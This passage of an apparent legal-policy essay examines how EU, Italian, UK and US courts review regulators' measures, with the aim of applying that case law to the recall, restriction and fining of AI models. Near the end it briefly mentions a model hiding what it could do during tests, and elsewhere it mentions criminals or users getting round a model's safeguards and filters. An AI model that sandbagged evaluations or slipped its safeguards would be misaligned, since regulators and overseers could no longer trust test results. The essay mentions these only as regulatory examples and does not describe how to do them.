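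Predictions about dangerous AI models often have this structure. The AI Office might forecast that a model will help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The criminals would have to get past the model's safeguards, obtain code that works, and get it into a hospital network. Under *Tetra Laval*, judges could ask what evidence supported each step, without having to make their own forecast. This is more demanding than *Ethyl*, which did not require the EPA to prove each step from exhaust pipe to illness. The difference may be smaller in a safety case, because *Pfizer* allows an authority to act on uncertain evidence when human health is at stake. The merger prohibited in *Tetra Laval* mostly threatened customers with higher prices.

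*Tetra Laval* also shows how a milder measure can succeed in court. Tetra had promised to keep Sidel separate from its carton business and not to make joint offers of cartons and bottle machines. The Commission had refused on principle to consider promises about future behaviour. Both courts held that it should have considered them, though it did not have to accept them. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it refused on principle to consider safeguards that a company has to maintain itself, such as a filter or a limit on who can use a model. After the first judgment, the Commission approved the merger in 2003 on condition that Tetra license some of its technology to others.

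A company that settles gives up most of this protection. Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), which concerned De Beers's commitment to stop buying rough diamonds from a Russian producer, the Court of Justice held that the Commission does not have to look for milder solutions when it accepts commitments. It only has to check that they address its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would also do so. A model provider that accepts a harsh restriction to end an investigation quickly will find it hard to argue later that the restriction is disproportionate.

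### How far may judges go into the science?

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints and many other products. In 2019 the Commission classified some of its powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, which meant warnings on the packaging. It followed the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, which had relied heavily on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing in fine particles.

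Such studies have a known weakness. A rat's lungs clog if it inhales too much of almost any dust, and tumours caused by clogging may be weak evidence of the risk to people who inhale far less. The committee therefore calculated how full the rats' lungs had become and decided that the study was still acceptable. It used the density of single particles in the calculation. But fine particles clump together, and the same weight takes up more room because the clumps contain gaps, so the lungs may have been much fuller than the committee thought.

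Paint manufacturers and suppliers sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in 2022. It found a manifest error because the committee had left a relevant factor out of its calculation. France, which had first proposed the classification, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had behaved like scientists. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, also thought the General Court had gone too far.

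On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals. It agreed that the General Court had exceeded its role in part of its reasoning by replacing the committee's view of a scientific matter with its own. But it upheld the result because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

So judges may find that the experts overlooked something, but they may not replace the experts' calculation with their own. Judges could annul the withdrawal if half of the chatbot's test conversations used a version without the maker's filter and the regulator treated them all alike. They could not annul it just because they thought the rate of dangerous answers was 2% and not 3%.

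This distinction is hard to maintain, because a judge has to understand some of the science to know that a factor is relevant. Only someone who knew that clumps take up more room would have noticed the committee's omission. With enough experts, a company could probably find an omitted factor in any evaluation of an AI model, because the results depend heavily on instructions, tools and settings. The regulator's best protection is to list the factors it knows about and explain why it gave some of them little weight, since the courts leave the weighing to it.

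### Fines are different

The AI Act gives EU judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they may cancel, reduce or increase them. The July amendments extend this to the AI Office's fines over AI systems and to its periodic penalties, which can reach 5% of a company's average daily income for each day of delay. Judges can replace the amount with one they think is right, without having to find a manifest error.

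They have used this power mostly in competition cases. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its position with the Android operating system. The General Court rejected part of the Commission's case in 2022 and set the fine itself, at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice upheld that fine on 2 July 2026, according to the Italian legal bulletin *Diritto e nuove tecnologie. Rubrica di aggiornamento dell’OGID* (2026). A company takes some risk by contesting the amount, because the courts can also increase it. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the General Court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF.

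The Court of Justice has also tightened its review of the reasoning behind fines. In *KME* (2011), a case about a copper-tube cartel, it held that the Commission's discretion does not excuse judges from reviewing the law and the facts in depth. Companies rely on the ruling because large fines resemble criminal punishment, for which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a full hearing before a court.

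If the Commission withdrew a model from the market and fined its maker €300 million, the judges could cut the fine to €200 million. But they could only uphold or annul the withdrawal, not replace it with an order to install a filter. Some EU agencies have boards of appeal that can replace the agency's decision with their own, but the AI Act did not create one for the AI Office. As in the US, judges look more closely at a payment than at a restriction that may cost the company more.

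A provider normally has just over two months to challenge a measure through an action for annulment, so it could not wait for a fine before suing. Suppose the Commission requested a recall under Article 93, the provider ignored the request without suing, and the Commission fined it a year later. The provider could ask the judges to reduce the fine, but if the request was a binding act, they would probably refuse to consider whether the recall had been justified.

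### Measures against AI companies in national courts

National courts will hear most challenges to national authorities' measures, and EU law does not require them to review those measures more closely than the EU courts do. The Court of Justice said so in *Upjohn* (1999), after the UK authorities withdrew the licence for the sleeping drug Halcion because of its side effects. Upjohn wanted a national court that could decide for itself whether the drug was safe. The Court held that it was enough for national judges to check the facts, the law and whether the authority had made a manifest error. Member states may still offer fuller review, so courts in Rome and Vienna could apply different tests to identical orders.

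The best-known national case about an AI company did not address the regulator's choice of measure. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April after the company agreed to cooperate, but ordered several changes and a public information campaign. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million. It accused the company of failing to report the fault, training its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, and having no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

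The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, shows that neither part of the decision took effect. Under Italian law, OpenAI's lawsuit automatically suspended the order for the campaign. On 21 March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI obtained a bank or insurance guarantee for the whole amount. A guarantee works for a fine, because the authority will be paid if it wins, but it could not make up for the harm done by a dangerous product that stayed on sale during the case.

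On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision because the Garante was the wrong authority. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles data across borders deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, during the Garante's case. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. In the Board's view, if the lead authority changes before a final decision, the new one takes over the case.

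The Garante replied that it had fined OpenAI only for breaches that were complete by February 2024 and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also have forced a court to examine the breaches in detail just to decide whether the authority had the power to examine them, and would have split one company's conduct between several authorities.

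The judge did not decide OpenAI's nine other objections, which included claims that the Garante had not properly investigated one of the breaches, that the fine was unfair, and that the campaign was disproportionate and lacked reasons. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in June that the court had never examined whether OpenAI obeyed the law. By the time of the ruling, the Garante had removed its decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

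The ruling follows from the Board's opinion, and a clear cut-off date is better than a dispute about when each breach ended. But the ruling allows a company to change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office in another country. OpenAI probably did not do this to avoid the fine, since by its own account it founded the Irish company in March 2023, six days before the ban, but another company could. The Garante can appeal only to Italy's highest court, on points of law.

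Two other cases appear to have produced no judgment on the measure so far. Early in 2025, the Garante restricted the use of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). No ruling on that order appears to have been reported. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent.

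## Should a court or tribunal be able to put its own measure in place?

EU judges can annul the health chatbot's withdrawal but cannot order a filter in its place, so the choice goes back to the regulator. A tribunal with the power to remake decisions could itself order the filter.

The standard of review determines how easily a tribunal can find a mistake in a decision, but not whether the tribunal may remake that decision. Even a tribunal that goes through all the evidence for itself may have to send the case back.

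Legislators usually give this power only to specialist bodies. A panel that includes an accountant or an engineer can follow evidence that most judges can't, so letting it choose the measure is less risky. If the panel has already spent weeks on that evidence, it can also finish the case, whereas a regulator starting again might need a year.

Sending a case back can still change the outcome. In 2014 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered HCA, a private healthcare company, to sell hospitals in London. The CMA later accepted that its analysis contained errors, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal cancelled the order. HCA wanted new people to make the next decision. According to Counsel's *HCA International Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority and another*, the Court of Appeal let the original group do it because a fair-minded observer would not see a real possibility of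 bias. In 2016 the CMA decided that HCA could keep its hospitals.

### Boards of appeal inside EU agencies

Several EU agencies, including those for chemicals, aviation safety and energy, have a board of appeal. Each board's members are independent of the officials whose decisions they check, and a company normally has to appeal to the board before it can go to the General Court.

The energy agency, ACER, settles questions that national energy regulators can't agree on. The British company Aquind wanted to lay a power cable between England and France, and asked for an exemption from EU rules that limit what cable owners may do with their income. ACER refused in June 2018. Aquind appealed on 17 August, and the Board of Appeal heard five of Aquind's experts on 26 September, according to the General Court's *Judgments nº T-735/18 of Tribunal General de la Unión Europea* (2020). The Board had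 two months to decide, and rejected the appeal on 17 October. It had reviewed the technical questions only for manifest errors, as EU judges do.

The General Court annulled the decision of ACER's Board of Appeal in November 2020, and the Court of Justice dismissed ACER's appeal in March 2023. Judges limit their review of technical decisions because they are not technical experts. The Board's members are current or former senior officials with experience of energy, so that reason did not apply to them. If the Board looked only for plain errors, and the General Court then looked only for plain errors in the Board's work, nobody would fully check ACER's judgment. Oosterhuis (2023), in *The CJEU Judgment in C-46/21 P, Aquind v ACER*, calls the boards "expert mechanisms of conflict resolution".

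A court or tribunal can carry out a full review without redoing the regulator's assessment from the start. In 2019 the General Court held that the chemicals agency's board must test a company's objections thoroughly but need not repeat the agency's whole assessment.

ACER had objected that its Board lacked the time and resources for full review. Legislators partly addressed this in 2019, before the Court of Justice ruled, when they doubled the Board's deadline to four months and removed its power to replace ACER's decisions. The Board can now confirm a decision or send it back, and ACER must follow the Board's ruling. The Board therefore reviews the technical work in full but leaves the final choice to the agency.

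Aquind won the argument about review but did not get its exemption. By the time the case returned to the Board, the UK had left the EU and the old rules on exemptions had lapsed. In *Aquind Ltd and Others v ACER* (2023), the General Court held that a body needs a legal basis that is still in force when it decides. Aquind lost again and appealed to the Court of Justice in August 2025, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER's interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025). An extra tier of review can be slow for regulators too. Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs* describes a dispute over the costs of congested power lines. ACER decided it in November 2020 and its Board confirmed the decision six months later, but the General Court annulled the Board's ruling in September 2024.

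An appeal to the chemicals agency's board automatically suspends the agency's decision, a rule that would be dangerous for AI. Suspension does little harm when the decision orders more tests on a chemical already in use. But if the AI Office had the same rule, a company could put a recalled model back on sale just by filing an appeal. An appeal to ACER's Board does not automatically suspend the decision, though the Board may suspend it if it sees a reason to.

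### How the UK divides the work

The UK Parliament has given some tribunals, but not others, the power to remake decisions. A tribunal hearing an appeal on the merits decides whether the regulator was right, while one hearing an appeal on judicial review principles decides only whether the regulator acted lawfully, rationally and fairly.

| Decision | Who hears the challenge | Test | Can it remake the decision? |
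|---|---|---|---|
| CMA finding that a company broke competition law | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Merits | Yes |
| CMA decision to block a merger | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review principles | No |
| Ofcom order or fine under the Online Safety Act | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review principles | No |
| Information Commissioner's fine or order | First-tier Tribunal | Merits | Yes |

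Ofcom used to face merits appeals over its decisions on telecoms. Parliament ended them in 2017, after the government argued that they were slow and expensive and favoured companies that could afford long cases. When Parliament gave the CMA new powers over the largest technology companies in 2024, it let companies appeal against fines on the merits, but allowed them to challenge most other measures only on judicial review principles.

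### Pfizer, Flynn and an epilepsy drug

The hardest test of the power to remake decisions came in a case about phenytoin, an old epilepsy drug. The Court of Appeal judges Green, Snowden and Zacaroli (2026) set out the facts in *Phenytoin II Appeal*. In September 2012 Pfizer sold the right to market its capsules to a small company, Flynn, for £1. Flynn dropped the brand name, which took the capsules out of a price-control scheme. Pfizer kept making the same capsules in Germany. The price of the most popular pack rose from £2.21 to £59.53, and the National Health Service's yearly bill rose from £2.3 million to £50 million.

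The CMA fined Pfizer £84.2 million and Flynn £5.2 million in 2016 for charging unfair prices (Slaughter and May's *Another instalment in the saga surrounding excessive pricing of drugs*). In 2018 the Competition Appeal Tribunal cancelled the finding that the prices were unfair, because the CMA had not looked closely enough at the price of phenytoin tablets or at the drug's value to patients. The Court of Appeal agreed with the Tribunal on those points in 2020. The CMA investigated again, reached the same conclusion in 2022 and imposed new fines of about £70 million.

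In November 2024 the tribunal cancelled that decision as well, and accused the CMA of bias. It decided for itself that both companies had broken the law, rather than sending the case back again, and imposed almost the same fines, reducing Pfizer's by 1%. Pfizer, Flynn and the CMA all appealed.

On 19 June 2026 the Court of Appeal set aside the tribunal's whole judgment. The tribunal had found errors that, on a fair reading, the CMA had not made, and the accusation of bias was wrong. There was therefore no reason to cancel the CMA's decision, so the tribunal had no decision to remake.

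The judges also considered whether the tribunal could have remade the decision if it had been right about the errors. The tribunal had the legal power, because the Competition Act lets it make any decision that the CMA could have made, but the judges held that it had used this power unfairly. A tribunal can correct an arithmetic slip straight away. Here, though, the tribunal had called the CMA's mistakes fundamental, and then replaced the CMA's analysis with one that nobody had put forward. It asked what an imaginary patient with epilepsy, who had a family doctor's knowledge of medicine and an above-average income, would pay for the capsules. Real patients pay at most a prescription charge, and the health service pays for the drug. The tribunal also lacked the figures to work out how much capital Flynn needed, so it made an assumption that it said favoured Flynn "on an industrial scale".

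According to Green and colleagues, the tribunal should first have explained why it was cancelling the decision and then asked the parties what should happen next. Pfizer and Flynn could have argued that the case should end, and the CMA could have asked for it to be sent back. If the tribunal was inclined to find against the companies, it should have warned them first, as the CMA must. Even the CMA, whose fines the tribunal had largely preserved, accepted that this criticism had merit.

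The tribunal's three members included a High Court judge and a professor. Their expertise did not prevent the mistake and may have contributed to it, because specialists are more likely to have a theory of their own. An AI tribunal could easily make the same mistake by requiring a filter of its own design instead of the chatbot's withdrawal, when neither the maker nor the regulator had had a chance to test that filter.

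The court left open whether to restore the CMA's decision and its fines. The fines were still unresolved on 28 August, when *Drug Rulings Clarify Pricing Test And Penalty Reviews* (Morrison, Carroll and Kloub, 2026) reviewed the case. The article also describes a 28 July ruling on the price of hydrocortisone, in which the same court upheld findings against several companies but returned their fines to the tribunal. Those fines came to about £100 million, according to Law360's *CMA Wins Drug Price Appeal But £100M Fines Face Review*. The tribunal had dismissed the companies' long arguments about the fines in two paragraphs. It could adopt the CMA's reasoning, but it had to answer the companies' arguments and explain why it agreed with the CMA.

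### The challenges to Ofcom

Two challenges by social media companies to Ofcom's work under the Online Safety Act were heard in 2026, and the court could not have put its own measure in place in either case.

Meta challenged how Ofcom calculates fines and fees. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", and it charges the companies it regulates fees on the same basis. Meta argues that only UK revenue should count, while Ofcom says its rules follow the plain meaning of the Act. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights to give evidence in landmark Meta case in the UK* notes that Meta's worldwide revenue exceeded $200 billion last year, so the maximum fine could be around $20 billion. 5Rights, a children's charity, joined the case on Ofcom's side, while the games company Epic and the trade association CCIA supported Meta (Figueiredo (2026), in *Meta’s UK online safety fee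 challenge set for October; interventions accepted*).

The High Court moved the hearing to October. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta's lawyers told the judges Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose fines of an "unprecedented level of magnitude". No judgment had been reported by early December. If Meta wins, the court may declare the rules unlawful and companies may get refunds, but Ofcom would write the new rules (Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026)). That division of work makes sense because judges can decide what Parliament meant by "worldwide" without knowing anything about online safety, but a new formula would affect every company that pays Ofcom's fees, and most of them are not in court.

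Meta, X and TikTok jointly challenged Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content, and lost in the autumn. They had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A tribunal with the power to remake decisions could have drawn up a shorter list of questions. That might have saved the companies some work, but it would have given other companies a reason to contest their own lists in court.

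### Clearview's fine

The best-known UK case about an AI company went to a tribunal that could replace the regulator's decision with its own. Clearview AI copied more than 20 billion photographs of faces from the internet and sold a search service to police forces. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. The First-tier Tribunal could have substituted a smaller fine or a narrower order, but in October 2023 it ruled that the Commissioner had no power over Clearview, because the company's customers were by then all foreign law enforcement and security bodies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, no judge had considered whether it was the right size or whether Clearview should have to delete the data.

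TikTok's case has followed a similar course. The Commissioner fined it £12.7 million in April 2023, partly for using the data of children under 13. In August 2026 the Upper Tribunal was still dealing with a preliminary question about the Commissioner's powers, on which the Commissioner won (Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026)). A judge in Rome also overturned OpenAI's fine on the question of which authority was in charge, without considering the amount. A company that doubts the regulator's power will usually argue that point first, since winning it ends the case. A tribunal's power to choose a better measure may therefore go unused for years.

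### Is the power worth having for AI?

The best argument for letting a tribunal remake decisions about AI is that the facts change quickly. Suppose the chatbot's maker adds its filter a week after the withdrawal and gets no dangerous answers in 2,000 new conversations. A tribunal hearing a merits appeal could consider that test and put the chatbot back on sale with the filter. Under ordinary judicial review, the maker could win only by showing that the original decision was faulty. Otherwise, it would have to ask the regulator to reconsider.

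The power can also end a dispute that would otherwise keep going back to the regulator for a new decision. The phenytoin case concerned prices dating from 2012, and the CMA had already decided it twice by 2024, so the tribunal understandably did not want a third attempt.

Letting a tribunal put its own measure in place has considerable drawbacks. A company that expects a second full hearing has less reason to show the regulator its best evidence at the start. The regulator has to argue the whole case again, using the same few engineers it needs for testing other models. A company with a weak case may still appeal, because the tribunal might soften the measure. Tribunals can deter such appeals if they can also make a measure harsher, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal can with fines, but they rarely use this power.

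A bigger problem is that it is harder to hold anyone responsible if the tribunal's measure fails. Suppose the tribunal orders a filter, users find a way round it a month later, and a patient takes a fatal dose. The regulator can say that it wanted the chatbot off the market. The tribunal has moved on to other cases and has no staff to monitor the filter. A minister could be questioned in Parliament about the regulator's decisions, but not usefully about the tribunal's.

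This objection is much weaker when the tribunal is remaking a fine. Nobody has to supervise a fine once the company has paid it, and if the tribunal sets it too low, the deterrent is weaker but the public is no less safe than the day before. A corrective order or a restriction needs somebody to check that it works and to change it when the model changes. In the 2024 Act, Parliament provided merits appeals for fines and judicial review for most other measures, which fits this difference well.

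For restrictions, ACER's present system is a better model than the Competition Appeal Tribunal's. Specialists could examine the evidence in full and make findings that bind the regulator, for example that a filter stops all but one in 10,000 dangerous answers. The regulator would then choose a measure that fits those findings and remain responsible for it. A tribunal could still correct a small, self-contained error itself, such as a 90-day restriction that the regulator meant to set at 60 days, provided both sides had been able to comment.

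### Who could sit on an AI tribunal?

Full review is useful only if the reviewers know enough, and the people who know most about advanced AI models mostly work for a handful of companies. Those companies can pay many times what a tribunal can. Former employees often still own shares in them or have signed agreements not to discuss their work.

Members would need to be independent of the whole industry, at least while they served and probably for some time before and afterwards. The usual rule requires only that they have no connection with the company in the case. But if the AI Office withdrew one company's model, that company's competitors would gain customers, so an engineer from a competitor would have an interest in upholding the withdrawal. If the competitor's own model had the same flaw, the engineer might instead have an interest in overturning it.

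Competition tribunals have a milder form of the same problem, since many competition economists earn money advising companies. They cope by using part-time members and checking for conflicts of interest in each case. But thousands of companies hire competition economists, so an economist who has worked for one can usually hear a case about another, whereas AI specialists have far fewer potential employers.

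The EU already needs experts for the AI Office's scientific panel, which is meant to have up to 60 members. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. Panel members could not hear appeals against decisions they had advised on, so an appeal board would have to recruit from the remaining experts. The UK would have a similar difficulty because the AI Security Institute employs many of the country's independent testers and might have produced the evidence in the case.

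Most disputes about measures do not depend on knowing how to train a frontier model, so the shortage of people with that knowledge is a limited problem. To decide whether a filter would have made the health chatbot safe, a panel would need a pharmacist who knows which doses are dangerous, a statistician who can judge what can be concluded from 200 conversations, and a security specialist who can assess how hard the filter is to bypass. Universities, hospitals and security firms employ such people. A few disputes would need deeper knowledge, for instance about whether a model was hiding what it could do during tests. For those, the panel could appoint an expert for that case, publish the expert's interests and let both sides question the expert.

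A small full-time panel with its own technical staff could probably work on these terms, but it would be hard to justify for the few cases that now exist. A list of approved part-time members would cost less and could grow if companies began to appeal.

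## Does court review slow intervention down?

A regulator that expects a lawsuit prepares for it before acting, by running more tests, answering more objections and writing longer explanations. There is limited evidence that this work has made regulators slow and timid, though many US scholars believe it has. Nearly all of that evidence concerns general rules, whereas most measures against AI systems so far have been orders to individual companies.

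### The ossification claim

At a conference in 1990, Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, said American rulemaking suffered from "ossification", the medical term for tissue hardening into bone. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, a 1992 article by the law professor Thomas McGarity, spread the idea.

To make most rules, a US agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final version, a procedure called notice and comment. McGarity argued that presidents, Congress and above all the courts had added so many demands that agencies were looking for ways to avoid the procedure. He blamed hard look review in particular. Officials can't know which comment a judge will later consider important, so they prepare a defence against all of them. McGarity expected agencies to write fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more proposals, and switch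 to methods that give the public less say. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, argued that an agency will seldom start writing a rule if it expects five to ten years of work and an even chance of losing in court.

The EPA's asbestos ban fits this account well, since the agency spent ten years on it, lost in court, and gave up. But we can't tell from a few famous failures what usually happens.

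### What the tests found

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) counts all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. In the later period, the department's output rose by more than half, and it completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before.

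The US Interior Department did become slower at making rules. It finished about 90% of its successful proposals within a year before 1976, and only 65% afterwards. But just 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. The explanations also improved. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could deal with public comments on a rule in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any.

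The study has limits, some of which Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. They measured time from when the department published a proposal, although agencies do much of the work before that. They also could not count rules that officials never proposed for fear of a lawsuit, the most worrying effect McGarity predicted. Most of the department's work concerns land and wildlife, so it rarely faces opponents like the chemical industry. It was slower when the science was disputed, as with endangered species. It finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with almost all its ordinary wildlife rules.

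Pierce's reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (GW Regulatory Studies Center), argues that the people who know each agency's work best consider the delays a serious problem. Their view deserves some weight because they see the rules that agencies never propose, though they also remember the worst cases best.

Other studies have mostly found little ossification. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time. Their data begin after ossification supposedly set in, so they could not compare it with an earlier period. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, William Jordan examined 71 cases that courts had sent back to agencies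 and concluded that court review had not significantly stopped the agencies from pursuing their goals. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that the agencies issued many rules, seemingly quickly, though leaders may judge their own agencies generously.

None of this evidence measures how federal agencies have reacted to the Supreme Court's latest rulings, *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), because the federal studies end years before either one. In *West Virginia*, the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency takes a step of major economic and political importance. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) notes that some people saw the two rulings as "ringing blows" to federal rulemaking.

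### Delay after a defeat

*Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wendy Wagner, 2012) examines what happens after an agency loses in court, using all 90 of the EPA's rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries. Only seven reached a court judgment, and environmental groups won almost every challenge they brought.

Their victories changed little. Judges had sent five of the rules back to the EPA to fix. By the time of the study it had fixed one, the rule for cement kilns, and that fix took ten years. Each new draft drew thousands of comments and new threats to sue. For some other industries, judges had cancelled the limits and the EPA had not replaced them, so no federal limit applied.

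Wagner also suspects that the threat of a lawsuit helps industry before a rule is final. Industry commented on far more of the rules than environmental groups did, and 85% of the EPA's changes to its proposals weakened them. But she could not separate the effect of feared lawsuits from that of persuasive comments.

Courts can also speed agencies up. Environmental groups sued over missed deadlines for 73% of the air rules, and in every case the EPA agreed to a timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that US agencies must act "within a reasonable time" even where a statute sets no deadline. A judge can order an agency that is very late to decide.

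*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* covers economically significant rules proposed over four years and reports that courts seemed more likely to overturn the rules that agencies had finished faster. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, found that courts were less likely to cancel rules with better economic analysis, but only if the agency had explained how it used the analysis. These are correlations, and agencies may hurry when a rule is controversial. They still suggest that a regulator with a week to spare should spend part of it explaining its tests.

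### From safety rules to recalls

Court review can also change the kind of measure a regulator chooses. Congress created the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to adopt safer technology. According to Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up on this and was ordering recalls of defective cars instead. They think court decisions drove the change. In an earlier article, they counted twelve court cases about NHTSA's rules, and the agency lost six of them. It lost only one case about recalls.

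To defend a rule, the agency must show that a technology will work and that carmakers can install it, but to defend a recall, it can point to parts that have already broken. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court sent back an early rule on automatic crash protection because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results. In a 1975 recall case, General Motors argued that its truck wheels had failed because owners overloaded them, and the D.C. Circuit replied that a manufacturer should expect some overloading.

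Recalls are a poor substitute for rules. They happen after parts have failed, and often after people have been hurt. They also can't help with a car that works as designed but has no airbags.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this account in testimony to the Senate. He argued that NHTSA never stopped making rules, and that its budget, public support and age explain the trend better than its defeats in court. A new agency writes the most obvious rules first, so its output would fall anyway. Mashaw and Harfst accept that Congress and the Reagan administration's hostility to regulation reinforced the change. They also say that orders from Congress pushed the agency back towards making rules from 1991 onwards. In *State Farm*, the agency's most famous defeat, the Supreme Court stopped it from scrapping a rule.

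The objections weaken the claim that courts caused the change on their own. But an agency must still prove more for a rule than for an order, and the difference would be just as large for AI. A rule requiring every developer to run certain tests before releasing a model has to make sense for companies and models that don't exist yet, while an order withdrawing one chatbot can rest on six dangerous answers. If judges demand much more evidence for rules than for orders, an AI regulator has a reason to wait for an incident and then act against one product. Waiting is less harmful for ordinary faults, because companies can repair software faster than cars, but a recall can't undo a cyberattack or take back instructions for making a weapon.

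### Emergency orders and rules

Regulators can sometimes act before they finish justifying the action. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry without first giving its owner a hearing, because inspectors considered the poultry rotten and the owner could sue afterwards. Many statutes now allow regulators to act first and hold a hearing later. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device will cause death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distributing it immediately, and must offer a hearing within ten days. If the health chatbot counted as a medical device, this power might apply to it.

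US aviation law holds the government to a stricter timetable than the supply-chain statute that the Pentagon used against Claude. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a pilot with an emergency order, the pilot can ask a separate board to check whether there really is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The supply-chain statute, as the D.C. Circuit noted, requires notice and a chance to reply "as soon as practicable" after the urgent problem is over, but it sets no number of days.

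Judges do not let the government act first and hold a hearing later if the danger is not urgent or the hearing comes too late. Lack of urgency was one of Lin's objections to the Pentagon's decision. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after officials found a drug in one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but objected that state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterward. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault.

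No hearing followed the June restriction on Anthropic's models. Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told members of Congress that the order followed the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release on 9 June, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A judge deciding whether the matter was urgent would also have wanted to know what had changed since then.

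Agencies can also issue a binding rule first and consult the public afterwards. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) discusses the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip public consultation when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency often then issues an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency collects comments. Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the Commerce Department used one in November 2026 to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. The department did not need to show good cause, because the export statute exempts it from consulting the public.

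Courts interpret the exception narrowly. In 2012 the EPA used it to let one manufacturer, Navistar, pay penalties and keep selling truck engines that exceeded pollution limits. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the rule because the only emergency was one Navistar had created for itself. Other shortcuts are risky too. In February 2024 the Energy Department set efficiency standards for cookers in a "direct final rule", without consulting the public first. Two and a half years later, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for the states that objected.

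### Interim measures and expiry dates

The Commission's power to order interim measures against AI models resembles an older power in EU competition law. The effects of such measures are hard to keep temporary. In July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which collected data on medicine sales, to license competitors to use its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. The president of the Court of First Instance suspended the order that autumn. Competitors that had built businesses on the licence would have been hard to remove from the market if IMS later won, so the interim measure might in effect have decided the case.

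The same reasoning favours interim AI measures that are easy to reverse, such as a 60-day limit on a chatbot's answers about doses, over those that are impossible to reverse, such as an order to publish a model's weights.

An expiry date is another way to limit the damage from acting early. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency standard without consultation if workers face a "grave danger", but has to replace it with an ordinary rule within six months. The deadline makes the agency do the work it skipped, but it can also raise the standard of proof. In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency standard on asbestos, estimating that six months of lower exposure would eventually save about 80 lives. The Fifth Circuit suspended it because the judges doubted the estimate and thought OSHA could have protected workers in the meantime by enforcing its existing rules on masks. A regulator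 that restricts an AI model for 60 days should therefore expect a court to ask what those 60 days would achieve.

### Keeping a measure in force during the case

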